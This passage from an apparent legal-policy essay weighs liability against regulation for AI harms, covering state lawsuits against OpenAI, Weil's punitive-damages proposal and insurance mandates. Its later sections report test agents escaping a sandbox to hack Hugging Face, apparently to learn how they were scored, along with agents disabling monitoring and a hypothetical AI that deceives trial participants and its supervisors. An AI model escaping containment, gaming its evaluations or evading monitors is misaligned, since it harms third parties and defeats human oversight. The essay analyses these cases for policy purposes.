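| Tobacco | 1950, major studies link smoking to lung cancer | 1994 | 1998 |
| Opioids | 1996, Purdue launches OxyContin | 2017 | 2021 |
| Social media | 2010, Instagram launches | 2023 | 2026 |
| AI chatbots | 2022, ChatGPT launches | 2026 | None yet |

Once many states were suing, they reached a settlement in three or four years. Most of the delay came earlier, while evidence accumulated and lawyers looked for a legal theory that worked. That earlier stage has shrunk from 44 years for tobacco to about four for chatbots. Attorneys general now have experienced teams and a choice of tested legal theories, and they are used to working together.

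But three years is a long time for a teenager. A child who was 14 when the states sued Meta was about 17 when the company settled. If the October 2026 suits against OpenAI take as long as the Meta case, they will end in 2029.

### What carries over to AI

In all three industries, internal documents and a large number of plaintiffs put pressure on companies to settle. The 42-state subpoena to OpenAI could produce both. Deception claims are the easiest to reuse against AI companies, because states can use internal documents much as they did against Instagram.

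Public nuisance may suit chatbots better than it suited opioids. The Oklahoma court rejected the claim against Johnson & Johnson partly because the company could not control a pill after selling it. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers that it controls, and can change or withdraw a model for every user at once. A developer that lets people download a model and run it themselves is more like a pill manufacturer. If New Mexico's order survives the appeal, it will also be an example of a court using nuisance law to restrict AI chatbots.

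The evidence of harm is weaker for chatbots than it was for tobacco. Scientists had studied smoking for more than forty years before Mississippi sued. Cigarettes are also much the same for everyone who smokes them, whereas a chatbot can help one teenager with algebra and encourage another's delusions. Long-term studies of chatbots have barely begun, so the states may have to rely on individual conversations and the company's own data.

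A chatbot company could easily copy some of Meta's terms, such as limiting teenagers' hours, checking users' ages, stopping notifications to teenagers at night and paying for an auditor. An enforceable rule against sycophancy would be harder to write. An auditor can count the hours a teenager spends online, but needs a test that both sides have agreed on to judge whether a chatbot flatters people too much. The company could then train its model to pass that test while leaving it almost as sycophantic in ordinary use.

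Settlements are also less effective when the product changes. The Master Settlement Agreement covers cigarettes, so it did not apply to the e-cigarettes that Juul began selling in 2015. By 2019 more than a quarter of high-school students were vaping, and states had to sue Juul separately. AI companies replace their products much faster. *Raine* and much of Florida's complaint centre on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, months before Florida sued. Instagram, by contrast, still had likes, notifications and a personalised feed when Meta settled, so the states could get an order against the features they had originally complained about.

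An AI settlement would last longer if it regulated what stays the same from one model to the next. It could require age checks, accurate advertising, a response to users in crisis and safety tests before each release. If its terms were more specific, the parties would probably have to keep going back to the judge to change them. In federal court, a party that wants to modify a consent judgment over the other side's objection generally has to show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. Arguing about that could take months, and by then the company may have released another model.

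## When does the threat of damages work better than rules set in advance?

A lawsuit that takes years can still prevent harm if companies expect to lose it and so take more care beforehand. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell compared the threat of a lawsuit with direct regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

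### Shavell's four factors

The threat of damages has an advantage over rules when companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them, as AI developers mostly do. A regulator that knows less than the company will require some precautions that cost more than they are worth and overlook others that are cheap. A company that expects to pay for harm can use what it knows to choose the precautions worth taking. AI developers employ many of the people who best understand the newest models, and they have test results and user conversations that no agency has. A government may still know more about particular dangers, such as how terrorists try to make pathogens.

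A developer's ability to pay favors damages for some harms and rules for others. A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Large AI developers can pay for a wrongful death, and probably for thousands, but not for a pandemic that a model helped someone start. Even a developer valued at a trillion dollars could not pay a trillion dollars in damages, because most of that value comes from investors' expectations of future profits, which would fall sharply as soon as the disaster became public. For harms on that scale, the threat of damages is too weak and rules look better.

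A company may also escape liability because nobody sues, or because the plaintiff cannot prove what happened. Plaintiffs in chatbot suits have unusually good evidence, since the conversation is often still in the victim's account. Harm is much harder to trace to a model that anyone can download. Ramakrishnan, the Yale law professor, points out that a developer running its own model can log who used it, while the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which downloaded model the attacker used. Some harms have no plausible defendant. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines Meta releasing a model that helps Chinese developers catch up. If OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous product to stay ahead, no court would make Meta pay for the injuries.

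Liability costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check companies that would never have harmed anyone. But each case is expensive. R Street's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, an essay from a free-market think tank, says that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar in tort costs goes to lawyers and overhead. That is probably too high. A 2022 study for the US Chamber of Commerce, which also campaigns against lawsuits, put the figure at about 47 cents. The comparison also depends on how many companies a regulator has to check. Inspecting the handful that train the most capable models would be fairly cheap, but inspecting the thousands of businesses that build products on those models would cost much more.

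Shavell thought that American practice broadly followed these factors, with courts handling ordinary accidents and regulators handling serious hazards to health and the environment. AI creates both kinds of risk. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), concludes that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk enough by itself, because regulators lack knowledge and some companies cannot pay damages or are never sued. Using both is therefore generally best.

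### What a company would spend to prevent a disaster

Suppose a developer's new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a $300 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. The expected harm (its size multiplied by its probability) would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. Society would avoid $500 million in expected harm for $300 million, so the company ought to take the precaution.

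Assume for now that the company must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If it could pay the whole $100 billion, the precaution would reduce its expected loss by $500 million, so it would buy it. If it can lose only $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, the precaution reduces its expected loss from $200 million to $100 million. Its shareholders would not gain from spending $300 million to save $100 million, even though the precaution is just as valuable to everyone else. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had more than $60 billion to lose.

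Now add a 50% chance that the company escapes liability altogether, perhaps because nobody can prove which model was involved. Its savings halve.

| Expected saving from the $300 million precaution | Company can pay $100 billion | Company can lose only $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of escaping liability | $500 million | $100 million |
| 50% chance of escaping liability | $250 million | $50 million |

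In the bottom row, even the company that could pay in full does not buy the precaution. Courts could correct for this by doubling the damages in successful cases. That would lead a company with $200 billion to buy the precaution, but it would not affect a company with $20 billion, which loses everything either way.

A regulator could order the company to take the precaution, whatever the company's wealth, but would have to know that the precaution exists and how well it works. If the precaution cut the risk only from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent $100 million of expected harm, and the order would waste $200 million.

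### The case for relying on liability

Congress has not created an AI regulator, but courts can act without one. A judge can apply the duty of reasonable care to a chatbot this year, as earlier judges applied it to railways and cars. A new agency would first need a statute, a budget and staff who understand language models.

Liability also covers harms that nobody predicted. A legislature writing chatbot rules in 2021 would probably have focused on insults and misinformation, and might well have missed the danger of a chatbot that agrees with everything a delusional user types. A family can sue over that harm without waiting for a rule against it. If the family wins, the damages go to them rather than to the government.

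Weil also argues that liability encourages safety research. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, and a regulator can only require precautions that already exist. A company that has to pay for the harm its systems cause has a reason to invent better ones.

R Street objects that litigation is too slow and unpredictable to guide anyone. The technology changes before courts settle what careful development means, and in the meantime companies design defensively and small ones cannot afford lawyers. R Street prefers voluntary standards, certification and informed consumers, with existing laws in reserve. That approach might work for people who choose to use a chatbot, but it offers much less to patients whose hospital is shut down by hackers using a model the patients had never heard of.

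Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, raises a related objection. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he considers it premature to rely on tort law while the norms of AI development are still forming. This is a difficulty for negligence, because a jury has to compare the company's conduct with what a reasonable developer would have done, and may not know what that is. It is less of a problem under strict liability, which requires no such comparison.

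### Weil's plan to charge companies for near misses

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the category of "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are subject to strict liability. Weil's examples are someone who blasts with dynamite and the owner of a pet tiger, who must pay for damage from flying rubble or a bite to a neighbour even if they took every reasonable precaution. Courts usually require such an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous, and it gets harder to argue that frontier AI development is uncommon as more companies build powerful models. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would drop that requirement because it exempts common activities, such as hunting and construction, however dangerous they are.

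Weil favors strict liability because, as he argues in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, negligence leaves the public to bear "reasonable" risks. In the example above, a company that bought the $300 million precaution might owe nothing under negligence if the disaster happened anyway. But the remaining 0.5% chance of a $100 billion harm is still $500 million of expected harm. Strict liability would make the company bear that expected cost too, which might persuade it to delay the release.

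Strict liability alone does not solve the problem of a company that has only $20 billion and causes more harm than it can pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil treats this problem as central and argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore collect the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

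He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures 100 people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of them, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That is an expected harm of $2 billion, so each participant would receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages. A large company can pay $2 billion, but no company could pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe.

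Weil admits that the legal obstacles are formidable. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. A legislature could remove that requirement, but not the constitutional limit on the size of awards. The award in his example is 200 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and almost all the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe would be other people.

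The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to guess at the same risk before a failure has revealed anything about the system. That is a fair point, although jurors who have just heard how a system deceived 100 people may well overestimate the danger.

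The example leaves out the chance that a deployment never produces a near miss that reaches court. If only one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, a company would expect to pay $200 million on average for imposing a $2 billion risk. To make up for that, the award would have to be ten times larger, and $20 billion might bankrupt the company after all.

A company could also train its models to avoid small, visible failures without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledged this possibility in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online summary of his proposal, and said the formula for punitive damages should therefore depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is linked to the catastrophic one. This is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity that no one knows how to measure.

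Weil, who makes the most ambitious argument for liability, believes state courts already have the power to adopt his version of punitive damages. But he would rather have a legislature pass a law adopting it, because companies need to know the rule before they release a model and court decisions may come too slowly.

### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it would make general-purpose models less useful. A developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but collect only part of the benefit, since most of the value of a good medical answer goes to the person who asked. For example, if a developer has to pay whenever someone uses its model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine to hurt themselves, it will make the model refuse such questions too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was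 unreasonable.

Shavell and Weil would handle this by charging developers for the harm and subsidizing the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the decision about the medicine, because the company would receive the money whether or not the model replied. Only a payment tied to that kind of reply would help. But a general-purpose model answers so many kinds of question that no legislature could write a subsidy for each.

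Negligence can also work better than strict liability on a company that cannot pay in full. Suppose a court would find a company negligent if it skipped the $300 million precaution but not if it bought it. Under strict liability, buying the precaution cuts the expected liability of the company with $20 billion by $100 million. Under negligence, the reduction is $200 million, because the precaution removes all of the expected liability instead of half. Both savings are less than the precaution's price, but the purchase makes sense under negligence once a company has $30 billion to lose, compared with $60 billion under strict liability. This assumes that the court judges the precaution correctly and that the company expects it to.

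Product liability has a different weakness, because it covers only products that a company sells or distributes. Unlike negligence, it cannot cover harm done with a model stolen from a badly secured server, or by agents that escape during internal testing, as OpenAI's did before they broke into Hugging Face.

In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law does not cover failures that current science cannot predict or prevent, because there is no precaution the company should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer has argued that nobody could have foreseen or stopped its model's behaviour.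 A jury would probably react badly to that defence, but a judge might be more receptive and could end the case early on the ground that legislators should decide which models companies may release.

Ramakrishnan would still change negligence law in two ways. The first is to cover more kinds of harm. Developers usually have a duty not to injure people physically, but only a narrow duty to protect them from financial loss or emotional distress. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take reasonable care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. An attorney general needs this change less, because UDAP statutes already cover financial loss.

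His other change would make carelessness easier to prove. Normally a plaintiff must show what the company did wrong, which can mean paying experts to go through years of test records. Independent experts are hard to find, because many people with the expertise used to work for the developers, hold shares in them or need their permission to study the models. Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone if it was bad enough, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. Courts have long allowed a similar inference when, say, a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. The company could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful, and in a stronger version of the proposal it would have to. Under either version, the Raines could get the question of carelessness to a jury with little more than the chat logs, though they would still have to prove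 that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

### Does liability discourage companies from looking for risks?

In a September 2024 newspaper article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI," Ramakrishnan warned that detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he had concluded that regulation was urgent, because dangerous capabilities had begun to emerge and he worried that liability could make companies less willing to investigate them.

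The threat of damages can discourage a company from testing its model for dangers, because a test that finds one creates evidence for a future plaintiff. The result may help to show that the model caused an injury. It may also show that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and chemicals have the same incentive to avoid testing, but regulators can require them to test. No federal agency has comparable power over AI developers, and few people outside those companies have the expertise to find the risks.

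Strict liability would give the company even more reason not to collect proof that the model caused the harm, because that proof would decide more cases.

Liability may also make a company in trouble more reckless. A company facing a judgment it cannot survive has little more to lose from a second disaster, so it might rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to pay.

Liability gives AI developers some reason to test their models, but it mainly rewards tests they expect to pass. In a negligence case, the jury considers what a reasonable company would have known, so a developer that skipped a test its competitors ran would look careless. However, a family suing over a missing test also has to show what it would have found. Good results help a developer in court. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for users'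 mental health, and that the model had passed.

Developers have published some results that a cautious lawyer would have advised against publishing. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point. Anthropic announced that it was holding back a model because of the model's hacking ability. So the threat of lawsuits has not stopped developers from publishing damaging results, although the allegation that one developer withheld incident information from California suggests that they don't disclose everything. The biological results concern a harm that has not happened, so no plaintiff can use them yet.

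Meta's experience is more worrying, because its internal studies became some of the states' best evidence against it. In September 2025, whistleblowers told Congress that after some of this research leaked in 2021, Meta's lawyers screened and sometimes blocked studies of children using its virtual-reality products. Meta denied suppressing research. Even if the whistleblowers are right, the company may have feared headlines more than lawsuits, and Ramakrishnan accepts that commercial pressure alone creates much of the incentive to suppress research.

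His argument is most convincing for injuries whose damages a company could afford, where one damaging document might add millions to a verdict. If a disaster would bankrupt the company anyway, the document makes little difference. Weil's proposed punitive damages would change that, because an internal estimate that a model had a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe would be the main exhibit in a $2 billion claim. The company would therefore have a strong reason never to make the estimate.

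Legislatures could reduce the problem. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer injures someone after failing to investigate the risk or hire independent evaluators, and personal liability for directors if the result is a catastrophe. Congress took another approach with hospitals in 2005, when it made many of the safety reports they send to specialist organisations confidential, so that plaintiffs generally cannot use them. A similar law for AI would encourage honest reporting, but it could deprive families like the Raines of the documents they need. Ramakrishnan doubts any adjustment to liability would be enough, and wants independent bodies with the legal power to check whether developers are looking for risks properly.

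### Could insurers do the checking?

Weil would give part of that job to insurance companies. He proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, and more of it for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money from investors to cover the risk could not release the model.

In the example, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. Even the company with only $20 billion would then spend $300 million on the precaution to save $500 million in premiums. To get the lower premium, it would have to show the insurer good evidence that the precaution worked, so testing would save it money. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy that much cover for losses it could otherwise leave with the victims.

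The scheme also needs insurers able to sell such a policy. They price car insurance using records of millions of accidents, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Nuclear power suggests how much cover might be available. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and an industry-wide pool raises the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to about that amount. Weil rejects this model for AI because it leaves the largest risks with the public. But if a long-established industry has only $16 billion of cover, a $100 billion policy for a new AI model may not exist at any price, in which case his requirement would work as a ban.

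Insurers have been wary of much smaller AI risks. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These changes mostly affect businesses that use AI, not the developers. An exclusion may make such a business more careful, since it has to bear the loss itself, but anyone it harms can then collect only what the business has.

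Insurance against hacking is probably the closest precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work Ramakrishnan cites, use it to argue that liability and insurance can improve AI safety only to a limited extent. Insurers that cover hacking have often relied on questionnaires about basic precautions. An AI insurer that did the same would learn whether a developer had tested its model, but not whether the tests were any good.

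## Can existing law act before an AI system hurts anyone?

If a dangerous AI test happens to hurt nobody, no family has a claim and insurers have no loss to study. This may be the most serious gap in existing law for the most capable AI, because developers experiment on their models before releasing them and also use unreleased models inside the company. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, correctly says that "No law has an AI exemption," but existing law helps only where it already forbids what the developer did, and no general law requires a company to keep its experimental software contained. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI to try to establish that duty under two older laws, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance.

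### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack when the models escaped their sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be sealed off. The models were running as agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. METR, an independent evaluator, found about 1,200 agents communicating on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 that joined the attack, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

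The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

Hugging Face could sue over its own costs, but those costs reflect what the agents did to one technology company and are a poor guide to what they might have done to a hospital. People who fear a future disaster are in a worse position, because a federal court requires an injury that has already happened or is imminent. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it destroyed the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 an appeals court said that a speculative fear of future harm was not enough. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes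 a lawsuit over the risk of human extinction, which the plaintiff brought after two years of trying to help state legislators write AI rules. In federal court, that suit would face the same objection.

An attorney general suing in state court can avoid this problem, which is the main reason California's case matters.

### Turning a near miss into a legal wrong

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive. Private plaintiffs, unlike government ones, must show that they lost money or property. A court can issue an injunction against a company that "proposes to engage" in a prohibited practice, so in principle it can block the practice before it starts.

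The deception claim concerns OpenAI's statements about its testing. According to the California Attorney General, the company assured the public that it kept experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. The state alleges that OpenAI instead deliberately removed safeguards during testing, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Arizona, in its suit over the same break-ins, has to argue that OpenAI's promises about a consumer product also covered its research. California's claim is less of a stretch because it can cite statements about the research itself.

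OpenAI could remedy a deception by promising less, so California needs the unfairness part of the law or the nuisance claim to change the testing. Under either, the judge could weigh the risks of the tests against their benefits. OpenAI can reasonably argue that developers have to switch off a model's refusals to measure how well it can hack. California answers that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI switched off the refusals in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A judge who agreed could require better containment and still allow the tests.

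The nuisance claim rests on 1872 provisions of the California Civil Code. They cover anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, and a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The break-in at a single company probably would not qualify as a public nuisance. So California's theory, as Boone describes it, is that OpenAI's conduct puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk, which makes the danger of another escape the nuisance.

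Courts sometimes treat a danger as a nuisance before an accident happens. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court closed a chemical-waste landfill above an abandoned coal mine and made the owner dig up the waste, although state regulators had given the site a permit. The village's experts had testified that the ground could sink and the chemicals could leak or explode. The court required a high probability of substantial injury, but one judge wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe. That would be a much better rule for AI, if California's courts would accept it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld most of an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, whether or not a child there had already been poisoned.

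Both cases involved hazards that experts could measure. A geologist can say how a mine is likely to collapse, and doctors know what lead does to children. Nobody can predict as confidently what an escaped agent will attack next or how often an escape would do serious damage. On the other hand, OpenAI was running these models itself, so it cannot argue, as Johnson & Johnson could in Oklahoma, that it no longer controlled the product.

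### Over eighty losses of control

The past attack matters to the nuisance claim mostly as evidence that the danger continues. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the state cites attacks on a store of widely used code and a foreign government's health databases, as well as an incident in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

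Eighty incidents is a worrying number, but a loss of control could mean anything from one stray request to a website to the takeover of a server, so a judge will need to know how many were serious. The danger also extends beyond testing. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If so, OpenAI may not know how many incidents there have been.

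California says it tried to find out and got "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of every incident it knows about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Both accounts can be true, because a company can publish a great deal about its most famous failure and still withhold the full list of incidents.

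A company can dispute the scope of a subpoena and make the state ask a judge to enforce it. Now that California has sued OpenAI, the state can also demand documents and question the company's staff under oath, but that will take months at least. In the meantime, the state has to argue that a danger is serious enough to need a court order while admitting that it does not know how large the danger is.

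### What California could win

California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and surrender any profits from the alleged conduct. The amount OpenAI could owe is uncertain. At $2,500 per violation, 80 losses of control would cost it $200,000, which it might spend on computing in a morning. If the court instead counted each person who saw a misleading statement about testing as a violation, the maximum penalty could reach billions of dollars. The profits would also be hard to calculate because an experimental model has no customers. The state would have to estimate how much OpenAI later earned as a result of careless testing.

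The injunction is therefore the most valuable remedy California could win. OpenAI has already made some of the obvious changes. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI will say that this leaves little for a judge to order, but a company can drop a voluntary safeguard when it becomes inconvenient. An injunction would let the state return to court if OpenAI did so, and the judge could also appoint someone to check that the safeguards stay in place.

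No court had ruled on California's claims by early December 2026. OpenAI objects that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The problem does extend beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed or confirmed that their models entered outside systems during tests. Other companies' carelessness is a weak defence, but it limits what this suit can achieve, because an injunction against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

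### Florida asks a judge to stop new models

Florida's June lawsuit is mainly about how OpenAI designed and marketed ChatGPT. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported the case's return from federal court. Less than three weeks after that report, on September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending.

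Florida's motion would stop OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). The motion also makes narrower requests, which Stan (2026) lists in *Stop calling it safe*. OpenAI would have to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting young children's data without parental consent, and stop misrepresenting the chatbot's safety and accuracy. It would also have to stop the chatbot from using humanlike language or prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

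To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff generally has to show four things:

1. It is substantially likely to win the case.
2. It will suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. No other legal remedy, such as damages later, would be adequate.
4. The order would serve the public interest.

Private plaintiffs rarely persuade a court to act before harm occurs. In 2025 a federal judge applying a similar test denied Elon Musk a preliminary injunction to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a forum post, quotes a commentator who wrote that the facts and the law must both clearly favor the plaintiff.

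A state can get an injunction more easily than a private plaintiff can. Florida courts have often presumed irreparable harm when a government sues under its police power, its general authority to protect health and safety. A judge can also excuse the state from posting a bond, the money a private plaintiff puts up to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A realistic bond for an injunction that halted OpenAI's research would be enormous.

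Florida has substantial evidence of danger. Its motion cites the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also relies on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI's public statements about its own incidents are generally admissible against it, but a news report of other people's findings is much weaker evidence.

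Florida also cites the AI industry's own statements to argue that the industry has asked the government to restrain it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, had said there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". According to Slashdot, the motion also cites an OpenAI essay and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees, both supporting enforced slowdowns if necessary.

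This is clever, but OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted policies covering the entire industry and "not just one company". Someone can sincerely want every developer to slow down and still think it useless or dangerous for one to stop alone. The statements are good evidence that the risk is real, but weaker evidence that this particular order would reduce it.

Florida's greater difficulty is connecting the order to the lawsuit. The state filed its complaint on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack. The nuisance count, as Walker and Lotz describe it, concerns releasing ChatGPT in Florida without proper safeguards. The complaint does say that the public will suffer irreparable injury unless a court temporarily and permanently stops "the acts and practices complained of", according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*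 (2026). But those acts and practices mostly concern a chatbot sold to the public. A judge could decide that OpenAI misled Florida parents and still see no basis in the complaint for stopping work on a model that nobody in Florida has used. Florida could reduce this problem by amending its complaint to cover dangerous testing, which California's complaint covered from the start.

### Could a state judge supervise AI development?

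If the judge granted the whole request, someone would have to decide which third parties could approve guardrails, what they should look for, and whether a small update to an existing model counts as a new one. The judge could not leave all of this for later, because Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it prohibits. An order that only required "safe guardrails" would probably fail on appeal.

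Judges have supervised industries before. After the US government and AT&T agreed in 1982 to break up the telephone monopoly, Judge Harold Greene oversaw the settlement until Congress replaced it with a statute in 1996. Regional telephone companies needed his permission to enter new lines of business, which in effect made him a national telecommunications regulator. Greene had advantages that a Highlands County judge would lack. AT&T had consented to the terms, which were fairly detailed, and telephone networks changed slowly compared with AI models. A judge can appoint an expert, but the expert would need standards to apply, and no Florida statute supplies any.

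OpenAI would also object that a Florida court was regulating research in California. A court can order a company within its jurisdiction to act elsewhere, but it is harder to say whether Florida's consumer and nuisance laws apply to a training run in another state.

OpenAI had already paused its most capable training when Florida filed its motion. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it resumed on October 1, three days after the filing. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December. If the judge grants any of Florida's requests, the most likely are those about misleading statements and children's data, because they follow from the complaint and a judge can tell fairly easily whether a company has obeyed them. Granting them would do very little about escaped agents.

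### What a statute can require without a lawsuit

A statute can require a developer to act before any case reaches court. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must cover internal use, including the possibility that a model will get around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they find from internal use, and they may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

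New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline and creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The European Union's AI Act goes further than either. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

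| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Duty to test | Only as the company's own plan provides | Only as the company's own plan provides | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

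The European Commission can also demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, including through its source code, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Florida wants a judge to create roughly the same powers ad hoc. The Commission can ask a developer for test results without first persuading a court that someone is likely to suffer irreparable harm, although the developer can challenge its decisions in court afterwards.

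A reporting duty would also have changed the dispute over the 80 losses of control, in which California's attorney general had to send subpoenas, argue over the answers and finally sue. If a statute had required a report of each one, the state would have had many of the details within days, and withholding them would itself have been a violation. But a deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed it. OpenAI says it did not know about the attack until the victim called. An inspector who examined the sandbox in June might have found the weakness, but neither American statute requires such an inspection.

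### Why California used older law

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the cover page of California's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance. The state could still invoke SB 53 indirectly, through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices. California has not explained why it didn't cite SB 53 on the cover page, but the law's text suggests several good reasons.

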